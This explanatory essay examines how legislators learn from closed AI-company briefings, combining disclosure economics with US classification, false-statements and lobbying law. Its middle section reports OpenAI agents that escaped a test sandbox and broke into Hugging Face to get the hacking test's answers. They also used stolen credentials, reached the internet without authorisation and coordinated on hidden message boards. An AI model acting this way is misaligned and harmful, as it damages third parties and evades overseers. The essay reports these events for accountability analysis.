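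Critics saw publicity as well as disclosure in OpenAI's announcement, on 21 July 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer of the software company Box, wrote that OpenAI got to show "unprecedented, frightening capability" while playing the responsible adult. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* OpenAI had written of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but an honest account of the break-in would also have made the models look powerful, so we can't tell from the wording alone what the company was trying to do. The announcement brought OpenAI investigations and a lawsuit as well as attention.

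Uncertainty about a company's motives can undo the benefit of knowing which tests it ran. Suppose the score now measures hacking ability, and legislators think the company is equally likely to want to look strong or harmless. A company that wants to look strong hides low scores and one that wants to look harmless hides high ones, so hearing nothing leaves legislators' estimate at 0.5. The first company then hides every score below 0.5, and the second hides every score above it. On average, half of all results stay hidden, even if legislators are certain that the company ran the test. Legislators therefore need to ask before a briefing what the company hopes to gain from it.

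### Separate audiences and rival speakers

A company also has to decide whether to speak to legislators alone or in public, where investors, customers and competitors are listening too. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, shows when this choice affects honesty, and finds that private talk can be either more or less truthful than public talk.

Suppose a company's new model is either powerful or modest. Investors pay more for a powerful model, and legislators regulate it more strictly. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how much the company gains by telling the truth instead of lying. A negative number means it would do better by lying.

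| | To investors alone | To legislators alone | To both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is powerful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The model is modest | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In private, a company with a modest model would exaggerate its abilities to investors, and a company with a powerful model would play them down to legislators, so neither audience can believe what it hears. A public statement reaches both audiences, and either lie would hurt the company more with one than it helped with the other. Farrell and Gibbons called this effect mutual discipline.

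A company that has found a dangerous flaw in its product may admit it to legislators in private but deny it in public. Suppose the company gains 1 by telling legislators the truth, because the government can help, but loses 3 if customers find out. Admitting the flaw in private would leave it 1 better off, but admitting it in public would leave it 2 worse off, so listeners could learn nothing from its public denials. This is the best argument for closed briefings, and it applies to facts that legislators can use and that would do harm or badly hurt the company if they became public. It is a poor argument for hearing in private general claims about how safe or capable a model is. Legislators would do better to ask whether the company would make the same claims to its investors.

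Legislators can also learn what a company has left out by hearing from someone who wants the opposite outcome. Milgrom and John Roberts studied this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a company has ten test results, six good and four bad, and shows legislators only the six good ones. A rival with the same results will show them the other four. Legislators then see all ten, even if they are too trusting to wonder what either side left out.

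A rival can supply what a company leaves out only if it knows the facts, can prove them and wants legislators to reach a different conclusion. AI developers often do not meet these conditions. They do not normally see each other's unpublished results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which briefed the same House committee's staff in April 2026, also had no reason to disagree about whether federal agencies should use models like theirs. A company harmed by another developer's model, or a researcher who has found traces of the damage, may be a better source.

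### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's conduct between July and September 2026 is a good case for these theories because outsiders later learned a fair amount about what had happened before each statement. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards off. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and mentioned a more capable, unreleased model.

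OpenAI made this damaging admission quickly. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had connected its agents to the break-in only the day before. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI may have expected it to trace the agents eventually. Even so, OpenAI did not wait for someone else to prove the connection before disclosing it.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's first account did not explain how the models had worked together or which of the company's own controls had failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details". John Schulman, a co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating, and a spokesperson promised a technical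 report once the review was complete. At this stage OpenAI could easily have been silent because it did not yet know the answers, and in Dye's theory that possibility protects a company that stays silent.

Hugging Face could have acted as the informed rival that Milgrom and Roberts describe, since it had its own records of the attack. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI, which owned the attacker, for "radical transparency" and for details of the hack that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But he also asked for $100 million of computing power to build defences, and Hugging Face was working with OpenAI on the investigation, so it had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the company.

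#### Altman's visit to Washington

On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI's Chris Lehane announced that Altman would give his briefings on the company's next models the following week. Lehane promised "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work, Claims Journal reported. According to The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), officials were designing a process for reviewing the safety of new models, and Altman would press for quick approval of OpenAI's. The company therefore needed its new models to look both powerful and safe.

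The Next Web also reported that the model Altman was bringing had hacked Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI updated its disclosure to say that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI did not say whether the new models belonged to the same family as the prototype or shared the abilities that had made the break-in possible. Members of Congress asked about this two weeks later.

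In the update, OpenAI also revealed that the models had used exposed passwords or other credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

Altman met senators on 29 July, and the hack came up "a little bit". Without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether he avoided the subject or the senators failed to press him. He may have told them something OpenAI had not published. A senator who had read the company's website that morning would have known about the other accounts, and could have asked how many there were in total and when the problem began.

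#### The requested briefing

Two days later Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing as soon as possible. They were concerned that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

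Two legislators asked OpenAI for the briefing, but no public report shows whether OpenAI gave it or refused. It may well have taken place in private.

On 10 August, Ramirez and 28 other House members signed a letter led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions, according to the Office of Representative Casar (2026). Two of the questions were how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government body, affected company or the public. In terms of Dye's theory, these are requests for the list of tests. With the answers, legislators would know how much evidence existed and could judge what OpenAI's silence meant.

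#### What OpenAI added in August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. According to its summary, the trouble began more than two months before the disclosure. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a system for storing software packages, and this grew into an unauthorised message board. Agents reached the internet on 26 May. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed activity on the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

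On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity knocked the storage system offline. It fixed some of the flaws and restarted the tests. OpenAI said the people leading that response had not understood why the message board was significant, and it acknowledged that it should have acted sooner on some early signs.

People inside a company know different things, though economists' theories treat the company as a single speaker that either knows a fact or does not. At OpenAI, one team had seen warning signs whose importance was not apparent to the people handling the July incident. An executive can sincerely tell a senator that the company knows of no other problems while a colleague has a record of one. Legislators would therefore learn more by asking who searched the company's records, and how, than by asking an executive what he knows.

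The reports also showed how large the operation had been. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that had investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, later testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the evaluation. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The original disclosure had described "a combination of OpenAI models", and few readers would have guessed from that phrase that hundreds of agents had worked together.

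OpenAI replied to the House members on 31 August, referring them to its report, a conference presentation and the outside investigation. Casar (2026) called this insufficient. He wrote that OpenAI still had not counted the times its models had reached the internet without permission, said how many boundary violations it had disclosed to anyone, or named a government agency it had shared information with about the incident. A footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but, by his account, did not describe or count them.

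This silence is more revealing than the gaps in July, because OpenAI had by then investigated for more than a month and legislators had asked it for specific numbers. It could have given a provisional count and explained the count's limits. The company would have struggled to claim that it had no information, though it may have had other reasons for holding back, such as an unfinished review or its lawyers' advice.

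#### Blumenthal's letter and later discoveries

On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that the agents' campaign had been "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had previously disclosed. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI had communicated for weeks. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), the researchers suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June and had taken steps to cut off access.

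If the researchers were right, someone at OpenAI knew about the German website before the July disclosure and Altman's visit. That would be the clearest sign of selective disclosure in the case, but it rests on their inference, and the people who wrote the disclosure may not have known about the website. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned that agents were using other sites and why it had not disclosed this. He also asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He set a deadline of 24 September for his seven questions, but it is unclear whether OpenAI answered them.

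To OpenAI's credit, it disclosed when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. In his letter, Blumenthal objected to the release of such a model, but he knew about the weakness because OpenAI had published it.

The next day Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions, due by 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its report, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans responded that it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Because the redactions were visible, Hawley could ask about them, whereas nobody at a private meeting can point to what an executive has left unsaid.

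Researchers outside the company made more discoveries a week later. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent strange files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Other researchers thought the agents had been looking for a way in. OpenAI said its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the activity appeared to go beyond what the report described. Neither side found evidence that it was part of the July attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

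OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. In one, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees did not know its AI was responsible until a safety group called the Nightingale Collective found out. The company's earlier silence therefore seems to have been innocent, but legislators were still left uninformed, since OpenAI could not have briefed them on its AI's role before it knew.

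The researchers did much of what Milgrom and Roberts expect of rival speakers. They had their own evidence, could show it to others and had no stake in OpenAI's next release. But they could get that evidence only because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. Outsiders would have had little to find if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

Hawley's subcommittee held a public hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had been invited but declined to appear. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never publicly report many such incidents. Altman had been willing to meet senators privately in July, but a public hearing would have added other audiences, including a legal group that had sued OpenAI the day before over the break-in and could have used his answers in court. In Farrell and Gibbons' terms, the group's presence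 might have made him less candid, though senators would have had his answers on the record.

OpenAI's choice of words may also have influenced the inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such terms draw investigators' attention to the models' behaviour and away from the decisions of the managers who set up the tests. Hawley's hearing was called "Rogue AI". OpenAI's August report did cover some of those decisions, including the decision to run the tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere. Legislators who had heard only that a model escaped would have had less reason to ask who made that decision.

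## The rules that bind those in the room

Many closed AI briefings are not subject to the strictest rules for either listeners or speakers. The information's classification status mainly determines what legislators may repeat afterward, and the reason for the meeting mainly determines what executives risk by misleading them.

### What the government can classify

Presidents set most of the rules on official secrets by executive order, an instruction to the executive branch. The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. Under the order, an official can classify information only if it meets four conditions:

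- The official holds the authority to classify, either as president, vice president or agency head or by written delegation.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to a listed category, such as intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that matter to national security.
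- The official expects its disclosure to damage national security and can describe the damage.

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on its own computers, at its own expense, and finds that the model can shut down the controls of a water plant. The result probably fits a listed category, and publishing it could do obvious harm. But the company did the work for itself, so the result fails the second condition and no official can classify it. The company may keep the result as a trade secret or describe it to a senator in an ordinary conversation. Other laws can still restrict what it shares. Export controls, for example, limit the technical information that a company may share with foreigners.

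Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the doctrine may well apply to AI. If a model produced a workable bomb design during a company's safety test, the transcript could be legally secret even if no official had seen it.

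The Energy Department's rules are more cautious than the doctrine's name suggests. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated nuclear information, and they must do so in writing and announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The courts have never settled how far the doctrine reaches. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

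### How a company briefing becomes classified

Government testing is the most likely way for findings about a company's model to become classified. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government produces these assessments, so it can classify them. A company could therefore be free to publish its own hacking score for a model, while its executives could face punishment for repeating the NSA's score.

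If an employee of a company working under a government contract believes that a new finding needs classification, the company must protect the finding and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Officials can also disclose secrets at a briefing. Axios reported that the classified House staff briefings of April 2026 touched on Chinese efforts to copy American models. If an intelligence officer had added classified information about those efforts, staff would have had to protect any notes that paraphrased it. The White House order also lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something that meets the usual conditions for classification.

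The rules are less clear when a company gives an agency its own test report. The second condition would then depend on whether the government "controls" the report. A 1995 White House order defined control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. Under that definition, an agency would not control a report that a company had written for itself. The current order does not define the word, so officials have more room to argue that they control their copy. They would have a much weaker case for controlling the copy on the company's computers.

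The company's staff may have to leave once a session includes classified material. With few exceptions, anyone receiving it needs an official finding that they are eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning they require the information for lawful government work. For example, a researcher who built a model but has no clearance could not stay to hear the NSA's assessment of it.

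Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, restrain competition or spare an organisation embarrassment. If they seriously doubt whether something needs to be secret, they must leave it unclassified. These limits should stop a friendly agency from using secrecy to protect a company's reputation. But they are hard to enforce, because only people already authorised to hold the material can see it and challenge its classification.

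Agencies also hold unclassified information that they have promised to keep private. Trump's order invites developers to give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under nondisclosure terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained a model and what happened when they tried to make it misbehave. Legislators would want the answers too, but outsiders cannot tell whether the nondisclosure terms make an exception for Congress. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies.

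### What listeners may write down and whom they may ask

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because by long custom their elected office makes them eligible to receive classified information. They are not entitled to all of it, since the executive branch decides who needs to know what it has classified.

Once in each two-year Congress, House members must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House allows. Senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee requires an additional oath from members and staff who want access.

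The limits on staff are tighter. Each House member may have only two aides with clearances, and neither can have access to sensitive compartmented information (the "SCI" in SCIF). Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, and can ask their party leaders for more. The House does not grant interim clearances, so a newly hired AI adviser has to wait for a full investigation before attending a classified briefing.

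Committee staff can receive higher clearances, but the chair decides which positions need them and must request them. On a Republican-led committee, the Democrats' best AI specialist therefore depends on the Republican chair for a clearance. Delia Ramirez, who missed the Mythos demonstration in May, could ask any aide who had attended to describe it. If that session had been classified, only a cleared aide could have told her the classified parts, and only in a suitably secure place.

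Rules on access and notes vary by committee. A House member who is not on the House Intelligence Committee needs the chair's permission to see its classified material, and the chair consults the senior minority member before deciding. The committee can provide the documents or only a spoken summary, and it decides whether the member may take notes or bring a cleared aide. The House Armed Services Committee, by contrast, has a rule meant to ensure access for any House member with a need to know.

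Storage rules also make classified notes harder to use. In the House, anything marked Top Secret must stay in a SCIF, and senators may not keep such papers in their personal offices. A member who wants to compare an official's statements from March and June may have to return to the secured room to read the earlier notes.

These rules make outside advice especially hard to get. A professor who could spot a flaw in the NSA's test would need a security clearance to see it, and the government's agreement that they needed to know. A legislator could ask an uncleared professor general questions about how such tests go wrong, but could not describe the result that prompted them. The government has good reason to keep details of an attack from people it has not vetted, but legislators will often be unable to judge those details without help.

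None of these restrictions applies to an unclassified company briefing. A company may ask its guests to keep the discussion confidential, and a guest who agrees and then talks might not be invited back. But a member can take notes back to the office and call a professor the same afternoon without breaking any secrecy law.

### What a legislator may reveal

A legislator who believes the public needs to know a secret has one strong legal protection, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause. Under it, nobody may question members "in any other Place" about what they say in either chamber. The framers wanted to stop presidents and hostile judges from intimidating the legislature.

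In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this protection goes. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings on the night of 29 June 1971. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of the Vietnam War, and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. He connected the papers to the subcommittee's work by suggesting that the war had left less money for public buildings. The government called the meeting unauthorised, but a lower court refused to examine the legislature's purposes so closely.

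The Supreme Court held that nobody could prosecute Gravel or compel him to answer questions about what he had done at the meeting. It also protected any act by his aide, Leonard Rodberg, that would have been protected if Gravel had done it himself, because members cannot do their work without help. But five of the nine justices refused to protect Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print the papers, since the Senate did not need a commercial edition for its deliberations. They also refused to protect crimes committed while preparing for a legislative act.

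Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, a senator who learned in a secured room that a model could disable hospital networks could reveal this in a committee hearing without fear of prosecution. Giving the same facts to a reporter would be much riskier. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the clause does not protect press releases or newsletters, even when they repeat a speech made in the chamber.

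The protection also leaves a senator exposed to the Senate. Each chamber can discipline its own members, and a two-thirds vote can expel one. The chambers' ethics committees can investigate leaks of intelligence information. Staff who break the security rules can lose their clearances and jobs, and Senate security officers can refer intentional violations to the Justice Department. (Separate laws forbid members and staff to trade shares on what they learn.)

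Legislators who want to publish lawfully can use the committees' procedures. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose a secret, and if the president objects, the matter can go to the full Senate. The process is slow, and a worried senator needs colleagues' votes.

*Gravel* is less reassuring for employees who bring secrets to Congress. The majority let a grand jury ask an aide where classified documents had come from, as long as the questions did not touch on a legislative act. Justice Potter Stewart objected that this could expose informants who had done nothing wrong and would speak to Congress only in confidence. His warning would apply to an engineer at an AI company who took a classified test result to a senator. The engineer might not have the protection that the senator would have for reading the result aloud in committee.

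### When misleading Congress is a crime

The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect the company's speakers. If they testify under oath at a hearing, a deliberate lie about something important can be perjury. Most closed briefings involve no oath, so the main law that might apply is the federal false-statements statute, section 1001 of the criminal code. It covers people who "knowingly and willfully" make a false statement that is material, or capable of influencing a decision. The maximum sentence is five years in most cases.

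Subsection (c) limits how the statute applies to statements made to legislators. The statute covers only administrative matters, such as claims for payment, documents that the law requires someone to submit, and any "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or other congressional body, in line with the chamber's rules. Congress adopted these limits in 1996, partly so that ordinary people and campaigners could argue with their representatives without risking prosecution.

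Lying to Congress during an investigation can be a crime even when the speaker is not under oath. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to the two congressional intelligence committees about plans for a Trump Tower in Moscow. The statute also covers a "review" but does not define the word, and it is doubtful whether it includes an informal briefing that a company has offered.

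In the OpenAI inquiries of 2026, whether a false answer is a crime could depend on who asked the question. A false answer in Senator Josh Hawley's investigation would probably fall under the statute if he was acting for his subcommittee. Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI a longer list of questions, but members writing on their own behalf do not normally exercise a committee's authority, so a false reply to them might not be a crime. A false statement in Altman's private meetings with senators in July would seem even harder to prosecute.

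A committee could reduce the doubt with little effort. Before the briefing, its chair could tell the company in writing that the session is part of a named review under the committee's rules, and ask a staff member to keep a record. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false, which is easier for a claim like "we found no escapes in testing" than for "we expect this model to be safe".

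The law does much less about omissions. Section 1001 also forbids concealing an important fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it. A federal appeals court applied this principle in 2008 to David Safavian, a former official convicted of concealing facts about his dealings with a lobbyist. The judges ruled that choosing to answer some of the government's questions did not give Safavian a duty to volunteer everything relevant. An AI executive who answers truthfully but leaves out the worst test result has usually committed no crime, so legislators need to ask about that result directly.

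### Whether a briefing counts as lobbying

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a "lobbying contact" is a communication with a senior official, a legislator or a legislator's staff, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, government policy or federal contracts. A company that employs its own lobbyists counts as its own client. A purely technical talk about how a model works might not meet this definition, but a discussion of export controls, or of which agencies should buy the model, probably would.

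An invitation from the committee does not by itself change this. The Act exempts testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information, but it has no general exemption for a spoken briefing that a legislator has requested. The table applies these rules and those on false statements to four common settings.

| Setting | Is a deliberate, important lie a crime? | Is it a lobbying contact? |
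|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony at a hearing | Yes | No |
| Written answers in a committee investigation | Yes | No, if the committee asked for specific information |
| Closed briefing at a committee's invitation | Only if it forms part of an investigation or review | Probably, if it concerns legislation, policy or contracts |
| Chief executive's private meeting with a senator | Probably not | Probably, if it concerns the same subjects |

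Even when a briefing counts as lobbying, the public learns little about it. A company's quarterly report gives its total spending on lobbying, the issues and bills involved, its lobbyists' names and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to list individual meetings, the legislators present or what they were told. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so the report need not name them, even if they are the person senators most wanted to meet. The Act also exempts contacts that a company could not report without illegally disclosing information, which might cover some classified briefings.

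The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its definition of an agency excludes Congress. A journalist can therefore request an AI company's emails with the Commerce Department, but has no similar right to the slides the company showed a House committee. Even with the emails, officials may withhold secrets and confidential business information.

Committees send their permanent records to the National Archives, which usually opens House records after 30 years and Senate records after 20. Sensitive files can stay closed for 50 years. The slides from a House briefing in 2026 might become public in 2056, if the committee kept a copy. Papers from a member's personal office belong to the member, who may destroy them.

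### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney hosted a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme for the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush had authorised the NSA to monitor international calls and emails of people inside the United States without court warrants. Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia had become the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. According to the news site Talking Points Memo, this was his first briefing on the programme, and he could not discuss it with his staff or with other senators, even those on his committee.

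Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or a lawyer. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", according to the text published by the progressive media watchdog Media Matters (2006). He kept a handwritten copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

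Rockefeller could have voiced his concerns in the Senate, and under *Gravel* nobody could have prosecuted him for it. But he would have exposed a counter-terrorism programme he did not feel able to judge, and the Senate could have punished him. A private letter avoided both dangers but put no pressure on the White House to change anything.

He released the letter in December 2005, days after the *New York Times* revealed the programme. UPI (2005) reported the letter as written proof that he had serious concerns as early as 2003. Bush and his advisers were then defending the surveillance partly by saying they had briefed congressional leaders. Some Democrats replied that they had never approved it, according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. The White House could truthfully say it had told them about the programme, but that did not mean they had consented to it.

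The committee's Republican chair, Pat Roberts, disputed Rockefeller's account. He told The Washington Times (2005) that he did not remember Rockefeller objecting at any of the many briefings they had attended together, and that Rockefeller had often voiced support for the programme to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. Both men could be right, since the letter is good evidence of what Rockefeller thought on one day in 2003 but does not prove what he said over the next two years. Voters could not check what he said because there was no public transcript.

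Later events supported Rockefeller's complaint about advice. In a 2009 report, the inspectors general of five agencies described how the White House had at first relied on the legal opinions of a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo. When other lawyers in the department gained access, they found serious flaws in his work. In March 2004, after several senior officials prepared to resign, Bush changed the programme. Rockefeller had been barred from consulting such lawyers, though a legal adviser alone might not have been enough for him to find the same flaws, because the department's lawyers had access to more than his short briefings.

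#### The Gang of Eight

The practice of briefing only a few legislators, as happened with Rockefeller, is older than the surveillance programme. Presidents must normally tell the full intelligence committees about secret operations. In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets them limit notice of a covert action, an operation meant to hide America's role, to the "Gang of Eight". The Congressional Research Service says this group consists of both parties' leaders in each chamber and each party's most senior member on the two intelligence committees. By custom, officials may take other especially sensitive matters only to the four committee leaders, known as the "Four Corners". Congress also uses small groups to oversee some secret weapons programmes.

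Defenders of these briefings argue that each extra listener adds a risk of exposure, and that a president who must tell either dozens of people or nobody may tell nobody. With a small group, elected members of both parties at least learn that an operation exists and can object before it goes wrong. The surveillance programme offers some support for this argument. It stayed out of the press for four years, and the one person who has publicly admitted tipping off the *New York Times*, Thomas Tamm, worked for the Justice Department, not Congress.

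The argument justifies keeping the group small better than it justifies a ban on advice. One cleared lawyer and one cleared engineer would have added only two people and could have helped members ask better questions. The legal basis for limiting the briefings was also doubtful. In January 2006 a Congressional Research Service analyst concluded that the limits appeared inconsistent with the law if the programme was intelligence collection rather than covert action. Rockefeller told The Washington Times that the real question was whether the administration had met its legal duty to inform Congress fully.

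Congress tightened the rules for notifying it of covert action in 2010. A president who restricts notice to the Gang of Eight must now give written reasons, and within 180 days must either inform the full intelligence committees or explain why the restriction should continue. The reform does not guarantee those eight members an independent expert while the restriction lasts.

Legislators can face limits like Rockefeller's on seeking advice about AI when the government holds the secret. The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee who heard about Mythos from the head of the NSA may have faced such limits if he told them classified facts. Senators who don't seek advice after an unclassified company briefing lack Rockefeller's excuse, because the law lets them ask anyone they like.

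Britain gives a more permanent role to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament then appoints them. Ministers cannot serve. Members are subject to the Official Secrets Act, so, unlike US senators, they accept a specific criminal-law duty of secrecy when they join. They have their own staff and can investigate a subject for months, which gives them a better chance of understanding it than Rockefeller had. But ministers can withhold some sensitive information, and the prime minister can require cuts to the committee's reports. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after an election and a long delay in appointing a new committee. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence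 agencies, and the 2013 law that set its powers does not name the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the science department. An AI company that wants to brief British legislators privately can therefore go to other members of Parliament, who lack the committee's staff and access to secrets.

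## Leaks, distorted retellings and trading on what was said

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a public hearing about a secret test of Anthropic's Mythos model. He said General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had privately told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Over the next two weeks, other people repeated, changed and partly corrected the claim, while most of those who knew what had happened said nothing.

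### What Warner said

Warner was then vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he spoke at the Banking Committee, where he also has a seat. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. Nobody from the NSA or Anthropic testified, so no witness could confirm or correct Warner's account.

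He was arguing that the government should require companies to test their most advanced models. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary testing by "a less ethical CEO". In context, he was citing the break-in as evidence of how much could go wrong if a careless company built a similar model.

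Nobody has said publicly whether the information was classified. Because Warner was speaking in a hearing, the Constitution would have protected him from prosecution either way.

### How the claim changed

The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June in *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), an article about the export controls that had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The article used his remark to show how powerful AI had become, but did not mention that the break-in was part of a test.

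A week later the quotation spread on social media, where some users wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, although it had not. Mishra (2026) dropped "almost" from the headline, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, but kept it in the summary.

Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, tried to correct the story on 21 June. According to Straight Arrow, he wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. Joshi was making an informed guess about the conditions, but others soon repeated it as fact. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* stated that the NSA had paired Mythos with other tools in a simulated environment. It also dated the test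 to 11 June, the day of the hearing. Kiteworks' *When AI Becomes the Red Team*, a post by a security company, added that the model had worked inside a replica of NSA systems with engineers present.

Some of these additions may be true, but none of the articles names anyone who took part in the test. The additions made the story less alarming, so readers who distrusted the viral version had little reason to question them. Virtual Uncle's article, written to debunk that version, credits Warner with a comparison between AI and encryption that appears to be the Economist's own.

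Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim.

### The official's account

On 23 June the Associated Press published a more careful account from an unnamed US official. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together. The testing was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to the model. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

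Finding a vulnerability is only the first step in a break-in. The attacker must also write code that exploits it, run that code on the target and get past any other defences. Some flaws take minutes to exploit, and others turn out to be useless.

The official's account is narrower than Warner's but does not prove him wrong. Mythos might have found flaws within hours and broken in later, or Rudd might have used "broke into" loosely. Warner might also have misremembered what Rudd said. Without a record of the conversation, the public cannot tell which happened.

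TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* then mixed the two accounts, summarising Warner as saying that the model had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems. Warner had used "almost all" to describe break-ins, and the official had mentioned only "certain" vulnerabilities.

### What the public could check

The hearing was open and PBS carried the video (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*), so anyone could check Warner's words, though they could check much less about the test.

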